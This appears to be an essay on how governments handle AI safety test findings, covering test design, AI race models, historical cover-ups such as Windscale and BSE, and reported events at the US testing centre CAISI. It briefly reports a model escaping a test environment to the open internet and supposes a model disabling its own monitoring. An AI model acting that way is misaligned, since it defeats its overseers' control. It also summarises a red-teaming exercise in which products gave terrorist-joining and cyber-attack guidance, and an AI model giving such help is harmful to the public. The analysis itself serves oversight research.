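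One way to build such a test is to choose the number of test runs. Suppose bad models misbehave in one run out of five, good models never do, and a model fails if it misbehaves even once. Twenty runs would pass about 60% of all models. Five runs would pass 73%, and 18% of the models that passed would be bad. With four runs that share would rise to 21%, and a public that understood the design would reject every model. The bias is hard to spot from the failures because every model that fails really is bad, so a critic would have to find the bad models that passed.

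The example depends on the public knowing how weak the test is. If people mistake a two-run test for a thorough one, the official can pass 86% of the models, and 30% of those will be bad. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite medical research as a field where the audience knows a study's design. Major medical journals will not consider a randomised trial unless the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling any patients. An AI tester could likewise state the number of runs, the tools and the pass mark before starting, although publishing the exact prompts might let a developer train its model to pass.

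The prosecutor's own version suits an agency that wants to raise the alarm. Suppose the public begins with a 30% belief that a model is dangerous and will grant emergency powers at 50%. The test most likely to win those powers flags every dangerous model and three out of seven safe ones, and it succeeds 60% of the time. A tester who provokes models with extreme scenarios may want to raise the alarm, or may only be trying not to miss anything. Real test designs come from budgets, habits and arguments between scientists, so a weak or harsh test does not by itself show that anyone meant to persuade. An official who rejects a cheap improvement after hearing what it would probably find is much more suspicious.

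### What rivals do with news about capability

Another argument for a government's silence is that rival countries, as well as voters, can read a published test report. In a race between countries, a rival that learns how capable the other side's models are may change how carefully it builds its own.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's does, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

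The authors compared teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and with teams that know everyone's. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

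In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a close race is dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader sets its safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a team that is 0.3 ahead when enmity is 1 accepts a 70% chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. They call the added danger from public information the curse of too much information. However, public information can be safer when enmity and μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, are both low.

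This result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a contest between two states in which luck also matters. They call a race "decisive" when a small lead makes victory very likely. They found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, because a state that learns it is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners. In one case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer once decisiveness passes 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 in capability minus safety gives about a 65% chance of winning.

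They illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". American leaders could not check the claim, believed they were behind, and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite about four months later. These cases make the mechanism clearer but don't test it, since a few episodes chosen as illustrations could fit several theories.

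*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before learning to control its risks, also makes the outcome depend on how hostile the states are to each other. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. The theory therefore gives no general answer for an official deciding whether to publish a model's hacking scores. The answer depends on how close the race is, how decisive a lead would be and how hostile the rivals are, and nobody can measure any of these precisely for AI.

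### News about danger is different

A capability score shows which country is ahead, while a misalignment finding that applies to both countries' models shows that winning the race may be worth less to either of them. The race models above do not cover misalignment findings of this kind. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety as a possible refinement but leave it out, so every team in their model already knows how much danger a given level of safety brings.

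In both models, the teams can also decide only how carefully to race, not whether to. If testers discovered an extra 50% chance of disaster that no precaution could reduce, every payoff would halve, so the teams' choices would not change. The curse of too much information therefore gives no reason to hide evidence of misalignment.

The result changes if countries can stop racing. Suppose two countries are equally capable, and each gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0.2 if the other does, 0.5 if both stop and 0 if there is a disaster. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

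| What the two countries do | Country's payoff with no hidden danger | Country's payoff with a 60% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| It races and the rival stops | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| It stops and the rival races | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Both stop | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With no hidden danger, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both know about the 60% danger, neither gains by racing while the other stops, so an agreement to stop could hold. But if only one country knows, its rival still believes the payoffs in the middle column and races. The country that knows then gets 0.24 if it races and 0.08 if it stops, so it races too, even though it expects a disaster. Keeping the finding secret has ruled out an agreement to stop, which was the only good outcome available. Sharing the finding doesn't guarantee an agreement, because two countries that distrust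 each other could both keep racing and get 0.24 each.

The Manhattan Project came close to this situation. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations. The calculations showed that this was improbable. If they had shown it was likely, the same danger would have applied to a German bomb, and telling Germany might have been safer than keeping the result secret.

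A country must also be able to act on the warning. An evaluation may show that a developer's AI is moving beyond what the developer can handle safely, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this helps only if someone can hold development back. A government that has already decided not to slow down has little use for a misalignment finding, which may be one reason it never asks for one.

A single report often reveals both a danger and a capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats misalignment as a danger that safety knowledge reduces and capability increases, because a more capable model is better able to escape control. A report that an American model disabled its own monitoring would warn Beijing about a fault that Chinese models may share, but it would also show how skilled the American model had become. An official could withhold the whole report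 to hide that skill, even though testers could often publish just the failure rate and the suspected cause.

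## What did governments do with safety findings about earlier technologies?

In October 1957 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, received a report explaining how a military reactor worked and how it had caught fire. He kept the report secret and gave Parliament a milder version. Historians can follow his decision closely because the government opened most of the files thirty years later. Three other cases are well documented: fallout from American nuclear tests, "mad cow" disease in Britain, and the stress tests regulators ran on banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

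### The Windscale fire

Windscale, in north-west England, made plutonium for British bombs. On 10 October 1957 its staff found a reactor core on fire, and the next morning they turned water on it. Managers told the men in the factory to stay indoors and wear face masks, according to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates. Nobody directly warned the public or the local schools. Macmillan told MPs that no warning was given because the measured radioactivity had never approached a level that might endanger the public. The smoke carried iodine-131 on to pasture, and iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland. Officials had about a month's milk from the surrounding 200 square miles destroyed, which greatly reduced the doses people received, according to *Airborne Radioiodine*.

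The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, appointed an inquiry into the fire under Sir William Penney, whose bomb programme used the plant's plutonium. His committee interviewed 37 people in ten days. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it concluded that operators had heated the reactor a second time "too soon and too rapidly" during maintenance, but that the response to the fire was prompt and efficient, and that harm to anyone's health was most unlikely. The committee also strongly criticised the plant's technical and organisational failings.

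Macmillan received the report on 29 October. He had been in Washington from 23 to 25 October, where he and President Eisenhower discussed exchanging information on nuclear weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. American law had blocked most such exchanges since 1946, and only Congress could change it. When MPs pressed Macmillan to publish the report, opposition leader Hugh Gaitskell asked him to hide nothing except on security grounds. Macmillan said he would consider it but also wanted to maintain the ["tremendous, unique reputation"](Hansard) of British scientists.

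On 8 November he published a White Paper containing what he called a "less technical version" of the report. He told the Commons there was no evidence of significant harm to ["any person, animal or property"](#), and an opposition politician repeated the phrase with approval, according to Hansard.

Another MP raised the export value of nuclear power stations, and Macmillan replied that an annex explained why such an accident could not happen at civil stations. The White Paper gave a security reason for withholding the original, which was a technical document about a defence installation. A peer in the House of Lords quoted the White Paper as saying that publication would not be "in the national interest".

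Files released in 1988 showed that Macmillan had ordered the report rewritten, told the Cabinet that publication would not be in the public interest, and tried hard to recall every copy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*. Mark Baker, the Authority's secretary in 1988, said the guidance had come from "a high political level" and mainly concerned how full disclosure would look to the Americans. Sun, an engineer at the site's present operator, relays a diary entry in which Macmillan worried that he might lose the support of Congress if the report was published. The evidence that Macmillan withheld the report is very strong, while the evidence for his motive is good but less direct, because Baker was speaking thirty years later and Sun's account is second-hand.

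The Los Angeles Times reports that members of the Authority were worried about the findings, while Nuclear Engineering International says the Authority wanted to publish them in full. Both could be true if its members disagreed or changed their minds. British officials gave information from the inquiry to a visiting team of American atomic experts, so Macmillan may have feared the reaction of Congress and the newspapers more than that of specialists.

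Governments often claim military secrecy for accident reports, as the United States did over a bomber crash in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Macmillan had a legitimate reason to keep part of Penney's report secret, because it discussed the lithium-magnesium cartridges that made tritium for hydrogen bombs. But that does not explain why the public could not read Penney's criticism of the management. Macmillan's public account was selective more than false. He admitted to "deficiencies in organisation", and Nuclear Engineering International judges that the White Paper summarised the cause of the accident faithfully.

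The government's selective account harmed the plant's staff. Macmillan's introduction blamed the accident partly on faults of judgement by unnamed operators. Within a month, their union complained that the scientist held responsible had been absent when the decision was made, according to The Press' *Accident at Windscale* (1957). The Authority's historian, Lorna Arnold, later concluded that the accident had become inevitable and that the operators had dealt with it courageously.

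Macmillan's reassurance about health has proved more justified than his secrecy. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* reports recent estimates that the fire released 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131, more than twice an earlier estimate of 740. Studies of people exposed as children have still found no significant rise in thyroid cancer, but calculations from the total radiation released suggest that it may have caused about 100 cancer deaths. Britain got its agreement with the United States in July 1958. The fire also led to a separate Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, so the government corrected some of the failings while keeping the report that described them secret.

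### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The United States began exploding nuclear weapons in the Nevada desert in 1951. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built the weapons, ran the tests and was responsible for telling people nearby whether they were safe. In May 1953 a test later nicknamed "Dirty Harry" dropped heavy fallout on St George, a small town in Utah. Monitors measured the radiation, and officials advised residents to stay indoors. In a booklet distributed in 1957, the AEC told people in the region that their best action was "not to be worried about fall-out".

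From 1951 the AEC told makers of photographic film where it expected fallout to land, because the particles fogged their products. It gave dairy farmers no comparable warning, although iodine-131 was reaching children through milk.

The AEC's own papers record the military motive. Minutes from February 1955 show Commissioner Thomas Murray insisting that nothing must interfere with the current series of tests. Ten years later, Edward Weiss of the Public Health Service found more leukaemia deaths than expected in south-western Utah. An AEC manager warned the commissioners in a memo that further health studies could bring bad publicity, lawsuits and trouble for the test programme. The government did not publish Weiss's paper, which became public only in 1979, after journalists used the Freedom of Information Act. The memo is unusually strong evidence because the manager described the political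 risks of further studies before anyone knew what they would show.

Ranchers who had lost thousands of sheep in 1953 sued the government over fallout, and Judge Sherman Christensen ruled against them in 1956. In 1982 he decided that government lawyers and officials had deceived his court, partly by withholding information and pressuring witnesses, but an appeals court overturned that decision. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), Judge Bruce Jenkins found that the government had negligently failed to monitor fallout properly or to teach residents simple precautions. He ruled for ten of the 24 people whose cases he tried first. An appeals court reversed his ruling, holding that the law made the government immune from such claims even if it had been negligent.

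Some of the early reassurance was probably sincere. In the early 1950s scientists disagreed about the danger of low doses, and monitors focused more on radiation from outside the body than on contaminated milk. That explanation is weaker for 1965, when officials already had a worrying study. Congress apologised in 1990 and offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers. The National Cancer Institute published its national estimate of iodine doses in 1997, fourteen years after Congress ordered the study. Its scientists later estimated that those doses would cause about 11,000 to 212,000 thyroid cancers.

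### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

British officials mostly believed what they told the public about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. Government vets identified the disease in November 1986, and the next month a senior pathologist warned colleagues that it could have severe consequences for exports and possibly for human health. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips found in 2000 that officials then restricted information about the disease for the first half of 1987. This slowed the reporting of cases and kept other scientists from helping.

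Britain's agriculture ministry told its ministers about BSE, or mad cow disease, in June 1987 but did not consult the government's chief medical officer until March 1988. A committee under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood concluded in February 1989 that the risk to humans was remote, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the conclusion far more often than the warning. In May 1990, after a cat had developed a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

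Reassurance also weakened the precautions. In November 1989 the government banned the use in human food of the cattle parts most likely to carry the infection. Because officials had presented the ban as an extra safeguard against a remote danger, some slaughterhouses and inspectors did not treat it as vital, and infected material continued to reach food. Officials who play down a hazard to prevent panic may also make the people responsible for controlling it less careful.

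On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in ten people. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. The Phillips inquiry concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE", but had believed the risk was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry also rejected the charge that the ministry had deliberately put farmers' interests ahead of consumers'. The trade motive is documented in the first months, but the government's sincere belief that the risk was remote explains most of what followed. In 2000 the government moved responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which could publish its advice to ministers.

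### Two sets of bank stress tests

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. In July 2010 European authorities published results for 91 banks. National supervisors ran the tests on their own countries' banks, using a common scenario. Only seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Both Irish banks tested, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. That November Ireland had to accept a rescue of €85 billion, including up to €35 billion for its banks. In March 2011 a tougher test, which used an outside firm's estimates of loan losses, found that four Irish banks needed another €24 billion.

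The design of the 2010 test helped produce the reassuring result. It counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading but not on the much larger amount they planned to keep, so it largely left out the risk of a government default, which worried investors most. It also did not examine whether lenders and depositors might withdraw their money, as they did from Irish banks that autumn. Neither choice proves bad faith. European governments had just created a fund to prevent defaults, and a test that assumed defaults would have implied that the fund might fail. Most banks also published their bond holdings, which let outside analysts run harsher tests.

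American regulators had published much worse news the year before. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve reported that the country's 19 largest banks could lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession deepened. It named ten that needed a total of $75 billion in new capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America alone. Confidence in the banks improved, and most of the ten raised the money from private investors. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, later described the exercise as a critical turning point in the crisis, though he was judging his own agency's work. Share prices had begun to recover in March, so the tests can't explain all of the improvement. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the Fed had reduced its estimates of several banks' shortfalls after the banks objected.

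The Americans could publish bad results more safely because they had money set aside to help weak banks. Before announcing the results, the Treasury promised capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise enough privately, so depositors who learned that a bank was short of money also knew who would supply it. Ireland had already guaranteed its banks' debts, and its own borrowing costs were rising. Announcing a huge shortfall would have revealed a bill that the state might be unable to pay.

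Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) explain this difference formally in *Runs versus Lemons*. When investors cannot tell sound banks from weak ones, they hesitate to fund any of them. A revealing test helps the sound banks but can start a run on the weak ones. A government with enough money can stop the run, so it can choose a more revealing test. It may also spend less overall, because private investors return once they know which banks are sound. A government without enough money has more reason to choose a vague test.

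An AI tester rarely has a remedy of this kind. If testers find that a widely used model deceives its users and nobody knows how to fix it, publishing the finding will lead people to demand action that the government may be unable to take. Governments would find it easier to be candid if they had a tested replacement model, or money to help agencies switch suppliers.

### What the cases have in common

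| Case | Main motive | What officials did | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale | Alliance, with military and export interests | Withheld the report and published a milder account | Release of archives after 30 years |
| Nevada fallout | Military | Reassured residents and left a health study unpublished | Information requests, Congress and lawsuits |
| BSE | Commercial at first, then fear of a public scare | Restricted information, then reassured the public | Human deaths, followed by an inquiry |
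| 2010 bank tests | Financial, including the cost to the state | Published results from a lenient test | Ireland's rescue four months later |

Governments rarely stayed completely silent. MPs knew about the report, so Macmillan could not deny that it existed, and he published a substitute that satisfied much of the demand. A partial account can prevent unravelling by giving people something less alarming to believe than the worst.

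Leaks did little to expose these four cases. That is surprising if infighting usually brings secrets out, but a cover-up that a leak ends within a week rarely becomes a famous case. How quickly these cases came to light depended more on how soon the danger caused harm that people could recognise. A failing bank runs out of money within months, whereas a cancer may appear decades after its cause and look like any other cancer. Misalignment could resemble either, depending on whether a model's faults cause an obvious accident or many small harms that nobody traces back to the model.

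Most of the reforms took safety judgements away from people with a stake in the result. Congress, for example, gave the Pentagon a weapons-testing office separate from the officials who buy the weapons. Creating a new body was not always enough. The European Banking Authority took over the European stress tests in 2011 but still relied heavily on national supervisors. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed its test that July but needed a rescue in October.

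These cases show how governments have mishandled safety findings, but not how often. Historians can count only the cases that came to light, and a suppressed finding is far more likely to come to light if a disaster follows. Suppose governments suppress 100 findings, and ten of them end in disaster. If nine of those ten become known, but only one in twenty of the other 90, disasters will make up about two-thirds of the known cases but only a tenth of all cases. Officials who publish an awkward finding on time are also easy to overlook, because no inquiry follows. The public record of even a famous case can remain incomplete. In January 1988, just after the Windscale files came out, Margaret Thatcher refused to list the papers her government was still withholding (Hansard, 1988).

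## What happened at the United States' AI testing centre?

The public evidence about CAISI, the American testing centre, is limited to a few letters, some official web pages and a good deal of reporting based on anonymous officials, whereas historians can read most of the Windscale files. The events began in the last months of the Biden administration, when CAISI's parent agency, NIST, helped to run a study.

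### The red-teaming report of 2024

In October 2024, volunteers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days attacking AI products to make them misbehave, a practice called red teaming. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. The organisers described it in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They chose the red teamers from the 30 best performers in an online contest that 457 people had entered that autumn, and four companies had applied to have their products tested. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, lists the products as Meta's Llama language model, Synthesia's avatar generator, the AI platform Anote and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco.

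The red teamers found 139 new ways round the products' safeguards. Llama gave them information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyber-attacks. The volunteers also had to judge whether NIST's list of generative-AI risks was a useful guide for such testing. They reportedly found some categories too vague to use, which made the results awkward for NIST as well as for the companies.

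The report was finished but unpublished when WIRED wrote about it in 2025. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If they were right, officials under President Biden guessed what their successors would dislike and acted without needing to be asked. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

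The organisers' paper is strong evidence that the exercise took place, although it refers to the sponsor only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". The evidence about motive is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources who offered different explanations. One participant suspected officials objected to topics linked to diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. Trump's AI action plan of July 2025 suggests his administration disliked some of the subject matter but not the method. It called for this kind of red teaming, but also for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework.

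Some of the volunteers' work became public. Kennedy and colleagues presented the exercise and its results at a workshop of the same conference a year later. In November 2025 NIST (2025) also published a report on the related pilot that included the online contest. That report is easy to mistake for the missing one. According to the abstract of *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Testers tried to make the applications reveal the endings of television programmes, recommend meals that broke a user's dietary restrictions, or invent travel information. Each task stood in for something more serious, so a leaked plot twist, for example, represented private or dangerous information. In the final, calibrated set of judgements, reviewers recorded rule breaches in 49 of 267 cases.

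NIST was therefore willing to publish failures under Trump, at least when the scenarios were tame and the report identified its example applications only by letter. A Meta product that explains how to join a terrorist group is much more embarrassing. This contrast is consistent with a wish to spare companies, but doesn't prove it. Both exercises mainly tested whether people could prompt a product into ignoring its safeguards, and neither tested for misalignment, as far as the published accounts show.

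### A four-day director and a deleted page

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and was removed four days later. The White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The removal is well established, but the evidence for the motive comes from unnamed officials. Their explanation fits the timing, and the press accounts broadly agree. None of those accounts connects his removal with a test result.

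White House officials may already have been helping to run the centre. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a senior Commerce Department official later told The Information, a news website, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two of them to co-manage it around this time. They were Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The new director, Chris Fall, had been advising the deputy commerce secretary and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

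In May, CAISI's announcement of its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from its website. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered CAISI to take it down while they finished the executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The Journal's story is also available from Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The motive may have been innocent, since officials were still arguing about which agency would lead the testing, and a page that appeared to settle the question may have seemed premature. Deleting the page also couldn't keep the agreements secret, because reporters had already covered them.

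That announcement also gave a figure of more than 40 completed evaluations. This isn't a count of published reports, so it can't show how many reports the government stopped when it halted publication a month later.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented the executive order Trump had signed the week before. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. The Journal attributed this to "people familiar with the matter". Some of them may have had a grievance, because the Journal also described officials who resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, praised Cairncross and said the whole administration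 was working closely together, but her published statement did not deny the instruction.

No written instruction is public. The claim is still fairly strong for one that rests on anonymous sources, because the sources named an official and gave a reason, and the White House had a chance to contradict them. The later accounts add less support than they might seem to, because the letters from a Republican senator and a Democratic representative that mention the halt both cite the Journal's story as a source.

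CAISI's private work continued in June, when the Commerce Department, citing national security, told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most advanced models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what happened. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later and said Anthropic had dealt with the government's safety concerns.

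The public could not compare either decision with the testers' findings. CAISI may have found a danger that justified the restrictions. Or it may have found nothing that set these models apart from others on the market, in which case publishing the findings would have embarrassed the officials who imposed the restrictions.

The halt had an exception. In July, CAISI and UK AISI issued a joint preliminary assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and NIST put it on its website. Officials evidently could still approve a report when they wanted one published. AP's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was correct in general but left out this exception.

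### Letters from both parties

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). That wording left them free to withhold the dangerous parts of a report and release the rest. Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA) in testing and accepted that adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that businesses could use CAISI's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek to avoid unsafe models.

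Fall resigned on 20 July. Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson, said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre for the time being (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The administration gave no reason. An unnamed department official said that Fall's appointment had been interim from the outset, and Raman had reportedly spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post. That is a plausible explanation for Fall's three-month tenure. Nothing public shows that he left because of the publication halt.

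On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, sent Lutnick a longer list of questions. He asked for the specific reasons for the two directors' departures, the deleted announcement and the halt, and set a deadline of 1 September. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) said that the White House had reportedly "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. That matches the reporting on Burns but overstates what is known about Fall.

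Khanna also complained, citing reports, that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on whether the models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. Trump's AI action plan had directed the centre to study this and, "as appropriate", to publish what it found. If those reports are accurate, the omitted results included some that would have embarrassed Beijing rather than an American company.

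Neither lawmaker accused the administration of hiding evidence of misalignment. Khanna came closest when he asked about a researcher's report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet, but that finding came from outside the government and had already appeared in the press. The letters are good evidence that people in both parties wanted CAISI to publish, but they contain no inside information about why it had stopped.

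### The new name and the White House

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI's new name probably follows from this order, so it is weak evidence that the centre's duties changed.

Changes in who supervises the centre matter more. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other named leaders were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. All four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and none works for the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre.

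Eight days later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The Commerce official who described Lutnick's earlier invitation said the department had asked the White House to help. Both officials spoke anonymously, and each account favoured the speaker's own side.

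AP's November account of informal reporting to a White House office relies on two former officials. The Information had spoken to a current White House official, so the two stories give each other some independent support. They don't match exactly, because AP did not name the office and an informal request to report is a smaller step than a transfer of staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

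An informal arrangement would make interference harder to trace, because an aide could ask for a softer report in conversation and leave no written record. Neither news story claims that this has happened. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, told AP that appointing intelligence and Pentagon officials to the new force showed that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. If he is right, the White House could keep all findings confidential rather than alter them.

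The centre was also weak at the time of these changes. It still had no permanent director in November, and AP put its annual allocation at $10 million. A higher figure of about $15 million for 2026 includes half of a $10 million government loan that the centre received over two years.

### Which explanation fits best?

Critics who spoke to AP feared that the White House would mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Private testing could benefit companies by showing them their models' faults without bad publicity. But much of the evidence suggests that the June halt was not meant to please the industry. OpenAI had just called for CAISI to receive more resources and responsibilities, and its representatives had talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. David Sacks was worried about overzealous testing by any agency. Cairncross, who reportedly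 helped to impose the halt, wanted model testing to give more weight to security, and analysts told the Journal that companies might face delays if security officials judged their models risky.

The centre's publications also did American companies some good. All the published assessments that Budd, Khanna and NDTV mentioned were of Chinese models, and Budd valued them partly because they compared those models with American ones. A government that only wanted to help its own industry would have had little reason to stop such reports. That motive fits the unpublished 2024 study better, because Meta's model was among the products that failed.

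A fight over territory explains more of what happened in 2026. Some administration officials gave the Journal that explanation for the halt, and separate evidence supports it. A national security memo published in June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies. The named participants included the centre's parent department but not the centre itself. The transfer planned in October would move the centre's leaders closer to the two White House officials already involved in running it.

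This explanation has two difficulties. If Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, they did not simply seize it from an unwilling department. And a struggle for control would not by itself require an end to publication, because the winner could have kept publishing under another name. The best link between the struggle and the silence is that published reports gave CAISI much of its public standing, so officials who wanted another body to lead the testing would gain from stopping the reports.

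Hostility to Anthropic is the most convincing explanation for Burns's removal, but it explains very little else. The deleted announcement concerned three of Anthropic's competitors, and the June halt covered every company's models. An official with a grudge against Anthropic would have had good reason to publish the faults in its models.

Security concerns were real and fit the timing of the halt. A detailed public assessment of a model as good at hacking as Mythos might help an attacker, and the executive order had just called for a classified way of judging such skills. It would have been reasonable to pause while officials worked out what they could safely release. Publishing the Kimi K3 assessment is consistent with that concern, since anyone could already download the model and test it.

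Security explains the deleted announcement less well, because the announcement named the companies and described the arrangements but contained no instructions for an attack. The explanation also became less persuasive over time, since the White House finished its testing framework in August but AP still described the centre as silent in November. If officials were worried only about dangerous technical detail, they could have followed Budd's suggestion and released the rest.

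Disorder explains some of the remaining facts. Burns, Fall and Raman all led the centre within four months. Burns's last employer was publicly known, so his appointment and removal suggest that nobody had checked with the White House first. A small staff without a settled leader could easily drop a section on Chinese propaganda from a report, or let a temporary halt drag on because no one had the authority to end it. But if the Journal's sources were right, someone instructed CAISI to halt and it complied, so disorder can't explain the halt itself.

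The most likely explanation therefore combines several causes. Burns lost his job because of the dispute with Anthropic. A contest between agencies and a reasonable concern about hacking skills probably led to the halt in June. It is harder to explain why the halt lasted so long, though confusion alone may account for it. Some officials may also have found the silence convenient and seen no reason to end it. That could amount to suppression, but the public evidence doesn't show what their motives were.

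No public document shows that officials buried a particular finding of misalignment at the centre. This is only modestly reassuring, because the halt would keep such a finding unpublished too. The centre had people who knew how to look for misalignment, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety in mid-2026, who had previously led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Congress could learn most from the tests that CAISI apparently ran on Anthropic's technology in June. A major government decision followed within days, so investigators could compare the testers' original results with the reasons officials gave for restricting the models and then releasing them.

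## Do governments stress the faults of rivals' models over those of their own?

In July 2026, a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, NIST posted two new ones on its website. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, from the company Z.ai. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later. Both exceptions to the halt concerned Chinese models. In August, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025.

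| Published | Model | Tester | Main finding | A result that complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption | Downloads had risen nearly 1,000% since January |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | CAISI | The best Chinese model yet, but behind the American leaders and heavily censored in Chinese | It beat every American model tested on one mathematics benchmark |
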